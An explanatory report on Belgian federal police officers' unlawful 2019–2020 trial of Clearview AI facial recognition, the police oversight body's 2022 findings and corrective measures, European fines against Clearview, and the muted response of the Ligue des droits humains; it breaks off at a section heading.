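# Belgian police use of Clearview AI and the response of the Ligue des droits humains

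## What is Clearview AI, and who are the Belgian bodies involved?

Clearview AI is an American company that lets police search a photograph of a face against billions of images copied from the internet. Between October 2019 and February 2020, members of Belgium's federal judicial police tried it, partly on photographs from child abuse cases. The federal police first told their data protection watchdog that they knew of no such use. The interior minister confirmed the use in October 2021, and the watchdog found it unlawful in February 2022. The initial denial caused controversy, as did the fact that officers had uploaded pictures of suspected abusers and their victims to a private company abroad, with no say in what it did with them.

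### How a search works

Clearview collects and processes images of faces before any police officer logs in. The UK's Upper Tribunal, in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), described how the company uses "crawlers", programs that move automatically from one web page to the next, to look for human faces on the public internet. The company copies each image it finds, along with some accompanying data. Its software then turns measurements of the face into a numerical code, called a biometric template, which can be compared with the codes of other faces. The Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia, Canada, described the process in much the same way in *Order P21-08*.

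The Belgian watchdog, the Organe de contrôle de l'information policière (COC), described how an officer uses Clearview in its inspection report of February 2022. The officer logs in and uploads a photograph. If it shows several people, the application picks out each face and searches for it separately. The software automatically computes a template of the face and compares it with those in the database. When it finds the same face, or a similar one, it displays the result with a link to the source of the picture, such as a Facebook page, an Instagram account or a news site. The officer can open the link and go on to other pages that may have more pictures of the same person.

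The search gives the officer a lead, and any name usually has to come from the linked page.

Clearview does all the matching itself, so the police have to send the photograph outside their own systems. The COC could not establish whether Clearview keeps only the template of an uploaded face or also the raw facial measurements behind it. It also pointed out that the software starts processing biometric data when it computes the template, before any comparison. Even a search that finds nothing therefore processes the biometric data of the person in the photograph. This matters in the Belgian case because the police maintained that none of their searches had helped an investigation.

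The COC calls the software's finding that two faces correspond a "hit". It becomes a "match" only when a competent officer has looked at the pictures and confirmed it. Belgium's Data Protection Act of 2018 requires this human check unless a law expressly allows a fully automated decision and provides safeguards. Clearview labels its own results "match" or "similar", but in the COC's terms both are only hits until an officer has confirmed them.

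It is hard to tell from the Belgian material how often such hits are wrong. In *Enquête de contrôle de l'Organe de contrôle de l'information policière*, the member of parliament Julie Chanson (2022) recorded the evidence that Frank Schuermans, one of the COC's three directors, gave to a parliamentary committee in March 2022. He said that facial recognition has a large margin of error and that he knew of only one independent study of its use by police, a very negative one from the University of Essex. The Essex study covered live trials by the London police, however, so its results apply only loosely to a service like Clearview.

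In live scanning, cameras in a station or shopping street capture everyone who walks past, and software compares their faces with a list of wanted or missing people. The COC calls this untargeted recognition and writes it as N:1, meaning many unknown faces against one list. In a targeted search, written 1:N, the police start with a face they have already selected, such as a suspect's or a victim's, and look for it in a large collection of images. The Belgian officers used Clearview for targeted searches. An earlier test by the police at Brussels Airport, which the COC had also stopped, used camera images of the public.

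The search is "targeted" only on the police's side, though. The database they search holds the faces of enormous numbers of people who are not suspected of anything and were never asked for their consent. According to Chanson, COC investigator Ronny Saelens gave the committee the example of an online condolence register. Anyone can open it, but a family that posts a photograph of a dead relative there hardly expects the police to run facial recognition on it.

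### The free trial

Clearview offered police a free 30-day trial, after which they had to pay. According to the COC, applicants clicked a "request trial" link and then read that the service was only for law enforcement personnel and that their superior had to vouch for them. After they registered, the company sent them a link to activate the account.

The COC doubted that Clearview carried out this check. It found no proof that a superior had vouched for any of the Belgian users, and it thought that an e-mail address ending in @police.belgium.eu was apparently enough to get in. Administrative staff have such addresses, and so do some outside consultants who do not belong to the police. This remains a suspicion, because it rests on missing paperwork and the COC had no power to inspect the company's procedures. It is a serious suspicion because the restriction to police is central to how Clearview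 presents its product.

According to the head of the federal police, the Belgian officers received their test licences through Europol, the EU's police agency, at a meeting in October 2019. Three members of the federal judicial police opened temporary accounts. Clearview later told the police that the accounts were last used on 10 February 2020, and that it then closed them because the trial was over. These dates are hard to reconcile with a 30-day limit. The officers may have opened their accounts at different times, the company may have let trials run longer, or its terms may have been looser in 2019 than when the COC looked at them. The COC did not look into the discrepancy. It noted that Clearview's e-mails urged account holders to run as many searches as possible, each of which gave the company another photograph.

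### The police, their watchdog and the human rights leagues

Belgium has a single police service with two levels, local and federal. The Commissioner General heads the federal police. Its criminal investigators belong to the Directorate-General of the Judicial Police, which includes DJSOC, the central directorate against serious and organised crime. DJSOC's child abuse unit used Clearview. Twice a year, members of the unit take part in Europol's Victim Identification Taskforce, in which investigators from many countries work together on images of abuse. The images in the Belgian case came from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects pictures, some of them from internet companies, of possible victims and offenders who have not yet been identified or located.

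The COC supervises the handling of police data in Belgium, while most other organisations answer to the general data protection authority, known in French as the APD. The Data Protection Act made the COC a full supervisory authority in 2018, adding to its existing task of checking how the police manage information under the Police Function Act of 1992. It oversees the federal police, every local force, the police inspectorate, and the unit that processes airline passenger data. It rules on complaints and can open investigations on its own initiative. If it finds a breach, it can recommend changes or, as a last resort, impose corrective measures (binding orders or formal warnings). The police have 30 days to challenge some of its decisions before a court of appeal.

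The COC has considerable powers but a very small staff. When Schuermans appeared before the committee in March 2022, it had nine people: three directors, three investigators, two lawyers and one IT employee, who, according to Chanson, spent much of the time on the COC's own security. The COC cannot inspect every police computer, and it depends a good deal on police chiefs answering truthfully. Schuermans made that point when he explained why the false answer of 2020 had troubled the COC so much.

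The COC's authority is also limited to the police. It cannot give orders to Clearview, and it could not verify the usage figures the company supplied. It does not supervise Europol either, because the European Data Protection Supervisor does that.

The Ligue des droits humains (LDH), the French-speaking Belgian human rights association, and its Dutch-speaking counterpart, the Liga voor Mensenrechten, are not part of this official structure. They often campaign together, including on police facial recognition. LDH also brings court cases, including a challenge to the Belgian law on airline passenger data. In June 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains v Conseil des ministres*, the EU's Court of Justice upheld the EU directive underlying that law but interpreted it narrowly, limiting what governments may do with the data.

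### Clearview's legal position in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies, including how Clearview collects its pictures. A separate EU directive, which Belgium implemented through its Data Protection Act, covers police use of personal data. A regulator can therefore find that Clearview's database violates the GDPR without ruling on any particular police force.

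In June 2020 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, told members of the European Parliament that it doubted whether any EU or national law gave police a basis for using a service like Clearview AI. Finland's data protection ombudsman later reprimanded the Finnish police for an experiment with Clearview much like the Belgian one.

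The campaign against Clearview itself grew in May 2021, when the British charity Privacy International and three allied groups filed complaints in five countries. All five authorities found against the company, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. The Dutch regulator later imposed the largest fine so far, which it described in *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, a notice on the EDPB's website.

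| Country | Date of decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| France | 16 December 2021 | Order to stop and to delete data within two months; fines of €20 million (October 2022) and €5.2 million (May 2023) for ignoring it |
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million fine |
| United Kingdom | 23 May 2022 | £7,552,800 fine and order to delete data; still before the courts |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million fine and order to delete data |
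| Austria | 10 May 2023 | Finding of illegality, without a fine or a general ban |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million fine and four orders, with further penalties for non-compliance |

The table does not include Belgium. Schuermans told the committee that only the APD could issue a Belgian order against the company, because the EDPB has no power to act for the whole Union.

The Dutch regulator announced its decision condemning Clearview's database on 3 September 2024. Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* quotes the regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, as saying that because Clearview breaks the law, using its services is also illegal. Clearview did not object to the decision and so lost its right to appeal.

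When the Dutch fine was announced, Clearview had not paid its French and Greek fines, according to Computable's *AP legt Clearview miljoenenboete op voor illegale gezichtsherkenning* (2024). In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers.

The database has kept growing. Clearview advertised more than 3 billion facial images around the time of the 2021 complaints and more than 10 billion when the COC wrote its report. Computable put the figure at 30 billion in September 2024. The latest figure, 60 billion faces, comes from the headline of Julie Vlačihová's June 2026 article on the Czech news site Lupa.cz, *60 miliard tváří*. The early numbers are the company's own publicity, and the later ones may well be too, so they are better evidence of growth than of exact size. Nothing in them suggests that the European orders have slowed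 the collecting.

Clearview's main legal fight has been in Britain, over whether European-style data protection law applies to it. It has no base in the UK, and its customers are police and security agencies abroad. In October 2023 a first tribunal accepted that this put its activities beyond the regulator's power, and quashed the fine. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling on 6 October 2025. The GDPR applies to a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people inside the territory, and the judges read "monitoring" broadly enough to include automatically collecting, sorting and storing data for later use, with no human watching. They also held that a company can fall under the law because its processing relates to monitoring by its customers, and that serving foreign governments did not exempt Clearview. The judges interpreted both the EU's regulation and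 the British version, but their ruling does not bind courts in Belgium or elsewhere in the EU.

The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the first tribunal to decide whether the fine was justified. Clearview obtained permission to appeal before that could happen, according to an update to *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), published by the British regulator, the ICO. The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview argued its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. Privacy International, which intervened on the ICO's side, replied that only states can claim the protection the company wants. The charity also argued that the whole appeal fails if the judges find that Clearview itself monitors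 people. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the charity's written case and warns that it is an opponent's account of Clearview's position. News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no judgment yet.

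## What did the police do with Clearview, and how did it become public?

The Belgian police first used Clearview in The Hague, where Europol's Victim Identification Taskforce met from 14 to 25 October 2019. The participants were working on NCMEC's images of unidentified victims and abusers. According to the COC's report, investigators from 24 countries watched a demonstration of Clearview that included searches on this material. At least one Belgian officer also ran searches there.

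The officers first tested the software on photographs of themselves, colleagues and acquaintances. They then uploaded the faces of victims and suspected abusers from the NCMEC cases. They mainly wanted the abusers' names and, if possible, where they lived, so that the police could open an investigation.

### Searches after the return to Belgium

The searches continued after the taskforce ended. In September 2021 the Commissioner General told the COC that one of the two Belgian participants had used the tool in Belgium, on NCMEC cases, for the few days left on the trial licence. But the last search was on 10 February 2020, 108 days after the meeting in The Hague ended.

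The officers' superiors in DJSOC's management heard about Clearview by word of mouth straight after the taskforce. By 7 November 2019 at the latest, an officer who had taken part had e-mailed them a written report on the mission. The federal judicial police later considered paying for the service but decided not to buy licences. The COC gives neither a date nor a reason for that decision. By considering a purchase, however, the directorate did more than overlook searches by one or two curious investigators. The COC did not find that anyone in charge had objected to the searches, which stopped when Clearview closed the accounts.

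The officers kept no record of what they had searched for. They did not log searches in the police databases because they did not consider them a formal step in an investigation. They thought of Clearview as a kind of internet search engine, and reasoned that people who post pictures of themselves online expose themselves to the police much as they do when they walk down a street. All that is now known about the searches comes from the mission report, the police's later inquiry, interviews with two DJSOC officers, and Clearview itself.

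### The first leak and the reply of May 2020

The American site BuzzFeed News published its first report on 27 February 2020, seventeen days after the last search. It had a list of Clearview's users, which hackers had stolen and which the company later admitted was genuine, according to The Brussels Times. The Flemish public broadcaster VRT covered the story the next day, and Belgian media reported that the country's police were using or had used the software. The federal police denied this, as several members of parliament recalled the following year.

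On 2 March the COC wrote to the Strategic Committee for Information and ICT, which advises the police on data and computing. The COC mentioned Clearview but asked more generally whether any part of the Belgian police, federal or local, was currently using facial recognition or experimenting with it, and if so, which part. Because the trial had ended three weeks earlier, the word "currently" meant that a bare "no" would have been literally correct, though hardly candid.

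The committee replied eleven weeks later, on 19 May 2020, without relying on that loophole. It said that, on the information available, there was no knowledge "at the organisational level of the Federal Police" of any use of facial recognition software in the police services. It added that there were no plans to use any, because that would need a firmer legal basis. But DJSOC, a directorate of the federal police, had had the written report for more than six months, so knowledge of the use was not limited to officers acting on their own. The COC later found that the reply was untrue.

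It is less clear who made this statement. The COC received it from the Strategic Committee and assumed that the federal police and the standing committee representing local forces had supplied the text, but elsewhere in the same report it calls the reply the Commissioner General's own letter. The COC also concluded that the judicial police had apparently not told the Commissioner General about the trial. The federal police as an organisation therefore gave a false answer, but the evidence does not show that the Commissioner General knew it was false.

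The COC believed what the police had told it, and until the summer of 2021 it told journalists who asked that the Belgian police did not use Clearview. This explains why one member of parliament later said that both the police and their watchdog had denied it.

### BuzzFeed's second report and the internal inquiry

On 25 August 2021 BuzzFeed published figures for 88 police forces in 24 countries outside the United States. It reported that the Belgian federal police had run between 101 and 500 searches. It also described the Europol meeting of October 2019, and a Europol spokesperson confirmed parts of that account. The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Van Ginneken (D66) en Bouchallikh (GroenLinks)* (2021) records that two Dutch members of parliament questioned their government two days after the BuzzFeed story, about news that the Dutch police had used Clearview after all.

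The Belgian federal police declined to comment to BuzzFeed. Accounts of what they said next differ. The Brussels Times, relying on the Belgian technology magazine Data News, reported that they had formally denied using the software, while adding that they were still asking their various services about it. Franky Demon, a Christian Democrat member of parliament, later gave an account of the same response in which the police said they were making enquiries and had no indications of use for the time being. Only the first account includes a denial, but in both the police responded before they had finished checking.

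The COC said publicly that an individual officer might have used a trial version. On 27 August it wrote to the Commissioner General, pointed out that the press reports did not match the May 2020 answer, and asked for the facts by 27 September.

The police's second internal inquiry was more thorough. According to the COC, the Commissioner General's office had to press the judicial police for an answer. Clearview confirmed by e-mail on 16 September that members of the federal police had used its service. The Directorate-General of the Judicial Police formally confirmed this on 19 September, nearly two years after its own directorate had received the mission report.

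The Commissioner General passed all this on to the COC on 22 September, in a letter that was not entirely consistent. It described searches an officer made after returning to Belgium, but also said the head of the service had confirmed that the judicial police had not used Clearview "in analyses". On 1 October the COC replied with nine questions, asking among other things for the start and end dates, the case numbers, the name of whoever had given permission, and a printout of a search result, even a negative one.

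### What the ministers said

Seven members of parliament questioned Interior Minister Annelies Verlinden on 6 October 2021. According to the verbatim record of the Chambre des représentants (2021), the lower house of the Belgian parliament, she said that two investigators had access to a trial licence during the taskforce meeting where the FBI presented Clearview. She said they ran a limited number of searches, using photographs of themselves and of cases from another country that the taskforce was examining. She added that the federal police would not use the software because Belgian law did not allow it.

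That was the first official public confirmation, but it was incomplete. Verlinden did not mention the searches made in Belgium after the taskforce, although the Commissioner General had told the COC about them two weeks before. She also did not give the number of searches, which the police had by then. The Green member Eva Platteau answered that she was reassured if matters had gone no further than the facts the minister had listed, but they had gone further.

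Other members were angrier. Nabil Boukili, of the left-wing PVDA-PTB, said that the police had lied twice, in 2020 and again that August. The socialist Hervé Rigot rejected the distinction between formal and informal use, since both were use. If the August statement was the denial that Data News reported, the police had indeed said something false both times. DJSOC's management knew the truth, but nothing shows that the people who answered the press did, so the statements may not have been lies.

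It is harder to attribute a denial to a minister. The members who spoke on 6 October attributed the denials to the federal police, as does The Brussels Times' *Belgian police illegally used facial recognition software*, which refers to a police spokesperson. Verlinden recalled that earlier parliamentary questions had received the reply that the federal police made no "structural" use of Clearview. If that was the wording, it was carefully limited. It was accurate about a trial on a handful of temporary accounts, but members of parliament could not have learned of the trial from it.

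Her predecessor, Pieter De Crem, was in office when the first story broke. Two of the members recalled what he had said in 2020. Kris Verduyckt, a Flemish socialist, said De Crem had been enthusiastic about the technology and had mentioned a police working group that was analysing the law and the need for a legal basis. Rigot said that in May 2020 De Crem had told his colleague Éric Thiébaut about a working group on facial recognition and the safeguards it would need. Neither said that De Crem had denied the use of Clearview. Both were political opponents speaking more than a year later, so their recollections are weak evidence of his exact words, but they would have had every reason to mention a denial if they remembered one.

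On 19 May 2020, the police told the COC that they had no plans to use such software. The working group raises doubts about that reply but does not necessarily contradict it, because a group can study the law without any decision to buy. After hearing Verlinden, Rigot doubted that the group had ever amounted to much.

The Commissioner General sent the COC the file of the internal inquiry on 18 October. On 3 November the European Data Protection Supervisor told the COC that it had issued an opinion on Europol's use of Clearview on 29 March 2021, five months before BuzzFeed's second report. The opinion came out later, with some passages removed.

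### How many searches, by whom and on whose pictures?

In an e-mail of September 2021, Clearview told the federal police that their officers had carried out 78 searches. BuzzFeed's range, based on Clearview's own leaked records, starts at 101, so the two figures cannot both be right if they measure the same thing.

The discrepancy between BuzzFeed's data and Clearview's figure of 78 could have an innocent explanation. Clearview searches separately for each face in a photograph, so 78 uploads could produce more than a hundred searches. BuzzFeed's data may also have covered accounts elsewhere in the federal police that the inquiry missed. No evidence supports either explanation. Clearview gave the figure of 78 in answer to a direct enquiry, which counts in its favour, but the company was facing complaints in several European countries by then and had reason to prefer a small number. Nobody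 in Belgium can check the figure without police logs. It also seems to include officers' pictures of themselves and people they knew, so the number of searches on victims and suspects was probably lower than 78 if Clearview counted correctly.

A smaller discrepancy concerns the number of people involved. The Commissioner General's letter of September 2021 and the minister both mentioned two investigators, but the file of 18 October showed three accounts. These figures are compatible if two officers received their licences through the taskforce and a colleague also signed up. The COC interviewed two DJSOC officers, and at the parliamentary hearing of March 2022, which Chanson recorded, Schuermans still said that two investigators had used the application. Three is therefore the best figure for registrations, but it is unknown whether the third person ever ran a search.

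The judicial police said on 19 September 2021 that the searches had not concerned any Belgian files. A month later the Commissioner General wrote that officers had used Clearview a few times "in the files of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in Belgium". The COC underlined "in Belgium" and said the two statements contradicted each other. The Commissioner General may just have worded the sentence loosely, using "in Belgium" to mean where the officers were and not where the cases came from.

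The searches took place before anyone had opened a Belgian criminal investigation, so formally there was no Belgian file. Some of the people in the pictures may still have been Belgian. The officers were searching because they did not know who these people were, and the COC found that it was no longer possible to work out which photographs they had used. The assurance that the cases were all foreign therefore reveals where the images came from but very little about the people in them. Whether the cases were foreign made no difference to the COC's legal assessment.

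In its article on Verlinden's confirmation, The Brussels Times also reported that further investigation had shown that officers ran searches at the request of Child Focus, the Belgian organisation for missing and sexually exploited children. It did not say whose investigation this was. The claim rests on this one article and remains unconfirmed. Verlinden did not say this in the debate, the COC's report does not mention Child Focus, and nobody raised it at the 2022 hearing. It is conceivable, though only a guess, that Child Focus was confused with the American centre, which has a similar name and task. A phrase like "the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in Belgium" could easily make a Belgian reader think of Child Focus.

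The police were at least consistent in saying that no search, in The Hague or afterwards, had produced anything useful to an investigation. That doesn't mean Clearview never found a matching face, and an officer who uploaded a picture of a colleague may well have got one. The COC could not verify the police's claim because it had no search records to inspect, so it had to take the word of the two investigators.

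## What did the police oversight body find and order?

On 4 February 2022 the COC adopted its report (DIO21006) on the police's use of Clearview. It found that the searches had no basis in Belgian law and that sending photographs to the company amounted to a data breach. It ordered the federal police to demand that Clearview delete the photographs.

The Organe de contrôle de l'information policière first sought written answers to nine questions it had sent the Commissioner General in October 2021. It asked for the dates and case numbers, any contract with Clearview, a description of the whole process from upload to result, and where the police kept the results. It then interviewed two DJSOC investigators, and finally checked what it had learned against the law. The Commissioner General received a draft on 10 January 2022 and used the right of reply on 28 January, enclosing a new note that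 reminded every federal police unit of the rules on personal data.

The COC could establish little about individual searches because it had no search logs and no authority over Clearview. Its legal conclusions are better supported because they depend on a few facts that the federal police did not contest, mainly that their officers had uploaded police photographs to a private American company.

### One photograph under Belgian law

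The COC considered a photograph of an unidentified child from one of the NCMEC cases to be police data even before an officer did anything with it. No Belgian investigation had begun, but a Belgian police service was handling the picture for police work. In the COC's view, that was enough to bring it under both the Data Protection Act and the Police Function Act.

Once the officer uploads the picture, Clearview's software computes a biometric template. Because a template can single out one person among millions, the law gives it extra protection. A clause added to the Police Function Act in 2019 allows the police, in very general terms, to process biometric data to identify suspects and missing persons, among others. The COC considered this too vague, because "biometric data" covers fingerprints, irises, voices and behaviour, and the risks vary with the technology. Following European case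 law, the COC wanted a specific rule on when the police may use facial recognition, under what conditions and with what safeguards.

At the parliamentary hearing of 9 March 2022, Ronny Saelens, the COC investigator, said that fingerprints are the only biometric data the Police Function Act mentions, according to Chanson's record. This conflicts with the COC's own account of the 2019 clause, but on either reading the Act has no rules for facial recognition.

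The child's age is a further obstacle. According to the COC, the police in principle need the consent of a parent or guardian to process a child victim's biometric data, unless there is a Belgian criminal case or a foreign one under the rules on mutual legal assistance. The police cannot ask the parents of a child they have not yet identified, so in practice the condition rules out the search until a formal case exists. The COC thought it almost inconceivable that parliament had this kind of investigation in mind when it passed the 2019 clause.

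The upload also broke the Police Function Act, which strictly limits who outside the police may receive police data. Certain Belgian public bodies with criminal justice or public security tasks can receive it, but private companies cannot, whether American or Belgian. Clearview was also not a processor, meaning a contractor that handles data on behalf of the police. To make such uploads legal, Parliament would therefore have to change the rules on recipients as well as pass a law on facial recognition.

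The photograph also left the European Union. The Data Protection Act allows such transfers if the European Commission has recognised the protection in the receiving country as adequate, if there are appropriate safeguards, or in narrow exceptional cases. The COC found that none of these applied. DJSOC had not checked what protection Clearview offered, and it had not made the written assessment that even an exceptional transfer would have required. The COC noted that Finland's data protection ombudsman had reached the same conclusion about the transfers in the Finnish police's experiment.

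From then on, the police could not control how long Clearview kept the picture or whether it used it commercially. The COC therefore called this a data breach, although there was no hack and the officers had sent the pictures themselves. The child and anyone else in the photograph had practically no chance of finding out.

Two pieces of paperwork were also missing. The judicial police should have carried out an impact assessment before the first search. For this, they would have had to work out what data they were processing, whether they had the power to process it, where it would go and how long it would stay there. The COC found no sign of an assessment, and the police did not claim to have made one. Schuermans told the committee that an assessment would have made it obvious that the searches were illegal.

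The officers should also have recorded each search. The Police Function Act and a 2002 ministerial directive require the police to keep track of how they handle investigative data.

### Why a trial on foreign cases was not exempt

Belgian law makes no exception for tests or pilot projects, as an earlier case at Brussels Airport had shown. *Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU member states* (Ragazzi, Kuskonmaz and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 2017 the airport acquired four cameras connected to facial recognition software for the airport police, and that nobody told the COC. The Commissioner General defended the experiment by comparing it to automatic number plate recognition, which the police may use. But the COC investigated in 2019, found no specific legal basis for the system and imposed a corrective measure to stop it.

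Ragazzi and colleagues place the airport experiment in a legal grey area because of how the police deployed the technology. According to the COC, the essential difference between the two trials was that the airport police had some control over the biometric processing, whereas DJSOC handed it over entirely to Clearview. However, DJSOC's searches were targeted and those at the airport were not.

Schuermans also told the committee that a trial stops being a trial once the police act on a result. He was speaking about future rules, but the point is also relevant to DJSOC's searches. Officers tried out the software on their own faces, but they also uploaded images of suspected abusers, hoping for names so that they could open investigations.

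The foreign origin of the cases did not change the COC's conclusion either. EU rules on police data protect people regardless of nationality or residence, and the COC focused on the fact that a Belgian service was responsible for the searches.

### The police's explanations

The investigators had thought of Clearview as a kind of internet search engine that gave them convenient access to public pictures. The COC replied that this view was far from self-evident and conflicted "to a certain extent" with data protection law, but it did not spell out how far the police may go in using public material. It was much firmer that each search was an investigative act, with all the duties that entails, because the officers used Clearview solely to identify victims and offenders. The COC objected both to officers looking at public photographs and to their giving a company photographs that were not public.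 The comparison with a search engine does not account for these uploads.

In its reply to the draft, the federal police pointed out that the judicial police had used Clearview briefly and on a very small scale, and that they had a heavy workload. The COC accepted that the officers had wanted to work efficiently, but it did not think these points changed anything, because pictures of victims, suspects and others had still ended up with Clearview. It was worried that the leadership of the judicial police apparently had not understood this. Clearview's business is collecting and processing faces, and the managers seem not to have asked what the company gained from a free trial.

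The Commissioner General attributed the false reply of May 2020 to a "concours de circonstances" (a combination of circumstances) that had disrupted the flow of information. On this account, the judicial police had not really meant to hide anything. The COC noted the explanation but did not endorse it. At the hearing, Schuermans spoke of faulty communication, adding "let's call it that", and left open whether the silence had been deliberate.

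The COC criticised the leadership of the judicial police most for this silence. It was milder about the investigators who had run the searches, whom it described as very dedicated. Their superiors had known about Clearview since the autumn of 2019 and had told neither the COC nor, apparently, the Commissioner General. Police services have a legal duty to cooperate with the COC, and it pointed out that withholding such information is an offence under the Data Protection Act. But it said that it was not its job to look for the individuals responsible, and it neither named anyone nor settled whether the silence was intentional.

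The COC still relies on honest answers. In January 2026 its chairman answered an EU questionnaire on police data for the EDPB's *Report on the application of the LED under Article 62 LED* (2026). The COC had at most ten operational staff, including its directors, and one IT expert, and the chairman called it "simply impossible" to keep up with the technologies that police forces were trying out. The COC can now consult the most important police databases directly from its own offices. This is an improvement, but it would not have exposed the Clearview searches, which left no trace in those databases.

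### Three recommendations and two corrective measures

The COC's first recommendation was to train police staff, including managers, in the legal limits on using open sources. Schuermans told the committee that data protection received too little attention even in the training of chief commissioners.

The COC also recommended a clear legal framework for trials that use police data. It did not oppose such trials in principle, and had suggested several times that parliament create a framework for them. Schuermans considered this the only way forward.

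The third recommendation concerned any future law on facial recognition, possibly after a moratorium. The COC wanted such a law to specify:

- the circumstances in which the police may use the technology;
- a role for the COC or a magistrate in checking that each use is necessary, proportionate and limited in time;
- how long the police may keep the template and the raw facial measurements;
- official approval of the software, including the minimum score for a hit, with regular checks of its reliability;
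- openness about how the processing works.

The COC used the existing rules on hidden police cameras as its model for the checks on each use. Schuermans acknowledged that the COC would need more staff to do this work.

The COC's two corrective measures were binding, unlike its recommendations. In the first, it ordered the federal police to follow the rules on data breaches and, as part of that, to call on Clearview to delete the photographs that DJSOC had supplied, along with the templates and raw biometric data derived from them. The police had two months to prove that they had complied. The second was a formal warning that any future use of Clearview, or of a similar application or database, would be illegal.

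The warning did not expressly cover software that compares photographs already in police databases. The Commissioner General had asked the COC whether current law permitted this. The COC declined to rule on it in a report about Clearview, but remarked that such uses would need clear and precise rules in the Police Function Act, which contained none. Its public position seems to have become more permissive, or at least more detailed, since then. In September 2024, Het Nieuwsblad's *Belgische politie mag Gezichtsherkenningssoftware gebruiken* (2024) reported that Belgian police were using programs similar to the one French police had used to identify suspects in the Mazan rape case. The COC insisted that police could use such programs only under two conditions.

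The federal police could have appealed against the Clearview decision within 30 days. They evidently did not, because the COC told the EU that nobody had challenged any of its decisions in court in 2022. It also reported one warning for that year, presumably the one about Clearview. When asked whether it had used its powers over data transfers, the COC said that it had investigated some transfers but imposed no corrective measures, which is harder to reconcile with the case. It may have filed the Clearview order under data breaches, the legal form the order took, but its answer gives European readers the impression that the case never happened.

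The Belgian police did not have to pay anything, and the COC reported no fines between January 2022 and August 2025. By contrast, Sweden's privacy regulator, IMY, fined the police there 2.5 million kronor in its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt brottsdatalagen* for using Clearview between the autumn of 2019 and 3 March 2020, almost exactly the period of the Belgian trial. As in Belgium, a few employees had used the application without prior authorisation, according to IMY's *Police unlawfully used facial recognition app*. IMY held the police as an organisation responsible for not doing enough to ensure, and be able to show, that they complied with the law.

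The European Data Protection Supervisor treated Europol more leniently. It looked into the matter after news that someone had demonstrated Clearview at the agency. EDPS (2022) explained that the supervisor had received assurances that Europol had not used the service "in any structural capacity", and would therefore give guidance and recommendations at that stage. Belgium's interior minister had used much the same word as "structural" in parliament about the federal police. The COC found the supervisor's findings largely parallel to its own, so the two bodies differed less in their view of the law than in how they responded.

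### Were the pictures deleted?

The COC could order the police to ask Clearview for deletion, but it could not make the company agree. Schuermans described this first measure as an obligation to make an effort and said the COC could do nothing more if Clearview ignored the request. The hearing record words the request more strongly in French, where the verb is "sommer" (to give formal notice), than in Dutch, where it is "aanzetten" (closer to urging).

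Likewise, the police had to prove only that they had done what the COC ordered, not that any photographs had been deleted. A copy of their letter to Clearview might have been enough.

Nobody could tell any longer which photographs the officers had used, so the police could hardly send Clearview a list. The company would have had to find the uploads through the officers' old accounts, if it still had those records.

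At the hearing, about a month before the deadline, Caroline Taquin of the liberal MR party cited press reports that the police had already written to Clearview. She asked whether the company had replied. Schuermans had no result to report, because the COC, with its small staff, did not check on such orders before the deadline. The deadline passed in April 2022, and there has been no public confirmation that the COC received the required proof or that the deletion took place. The COC may have received the proof without publishing it.

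Clearview's response to the French regulator, CNIL, does not inspire much confidence. In July 2022, CNIL's investigator sent the company a report listing its breaches of the GDPR, and Clearview submitted no written observations, according to CNIL's *Deliberation of the Restricted Committee No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022* (2022). A request from a former trial customer carries less weight than a regulator's case, although granting it would have required much less of Clearview.

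The people in the photographs could not press for deletion themselves. The socialist Hervé Rigot asked whether the police had informed them so that they could assert their rights. Schuermans said the police had not, and could not have, because they did not know who the people were. That is true of the unidentified victims and suspects, but officers had also uploaded pictures of colleagues and acquaintances, whom they could easily have told.

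## How did the Ligue des droits humains and its allies respond?

LDH said very little about Clearview itself. It focused on broader campaigns against facial recognition, while other organisations, mostly abroad, challenged the company.

### One sentence in an annual report

The only known comment on the case by the Ligue des droits humains (LDH) from 2021 or 2022 is a sentence in its annual report for 2021, *État des droits humains en Belgique* (2022). In an article on algorithms, its communications officer, Aline Wavreille, wrote that according to the newspaper Le Soir the federal police had tested Clearview although Belgian law did not allow it. She mentioned it alongside a European Parliament resolution from the same month, October 2021, that called for a ban on the automated recognition of people in public places. The report's review of the year does not include the case. Its October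 entries are a climate march and a court ruling against trade unionists who had blocked a motorway.

The article focused more on cameras. Police zones in Brussels run software on live images to spot gatherings, people loitering near cars, dumped rubbish and smoke. Corentin Debailleul, a geographer at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, told LDH that there is nothing wrong with a gathering, but that software detects one easily because it shows up as a patch of pixels. He worried that the police might end up looking for whatever the software finds easily. He wanted politicians to slow down and settle what such tools are for, who decides on them and how people can challenge the results, rather than scrap the tools altogether.

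LDH presented the annual report to Brussels's French-speaking parliament on 13 May 2022, three months after the COC's decision, according to the Parlement francophone bruxellois' *Compte rendu* (2022).

There is no known separate LDH statement or legal complaint about Clearview, although a short press release could easily have been missed. LDH is willing to go to court, and in April 2021 it won a case before Belgium's Constitutional Court, which annulled part of the law on storing telephone and internet records. LDH may have seen no need to file a complaint about Clearview because the COC was already investigating.

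Privacy International, noyb, the Hermes Center in Italy and Homo Digitalis in Greece filed the May 2021 complaints against Clearview, none of them with a Belgian regulator. Reclaim Your Face's *About ClearviewAI's mockery of human rights, those fighting it* lists Belgium among the countries where campaigners had acted against Clearview, but its paragraph on Belgium describes only the interior ministry's admission and the COC's finding. It also attributes earlier denials of the use to the ministry, whereas the denials on record came from the federal police.

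### Reclaim Your Face and Protect My Face

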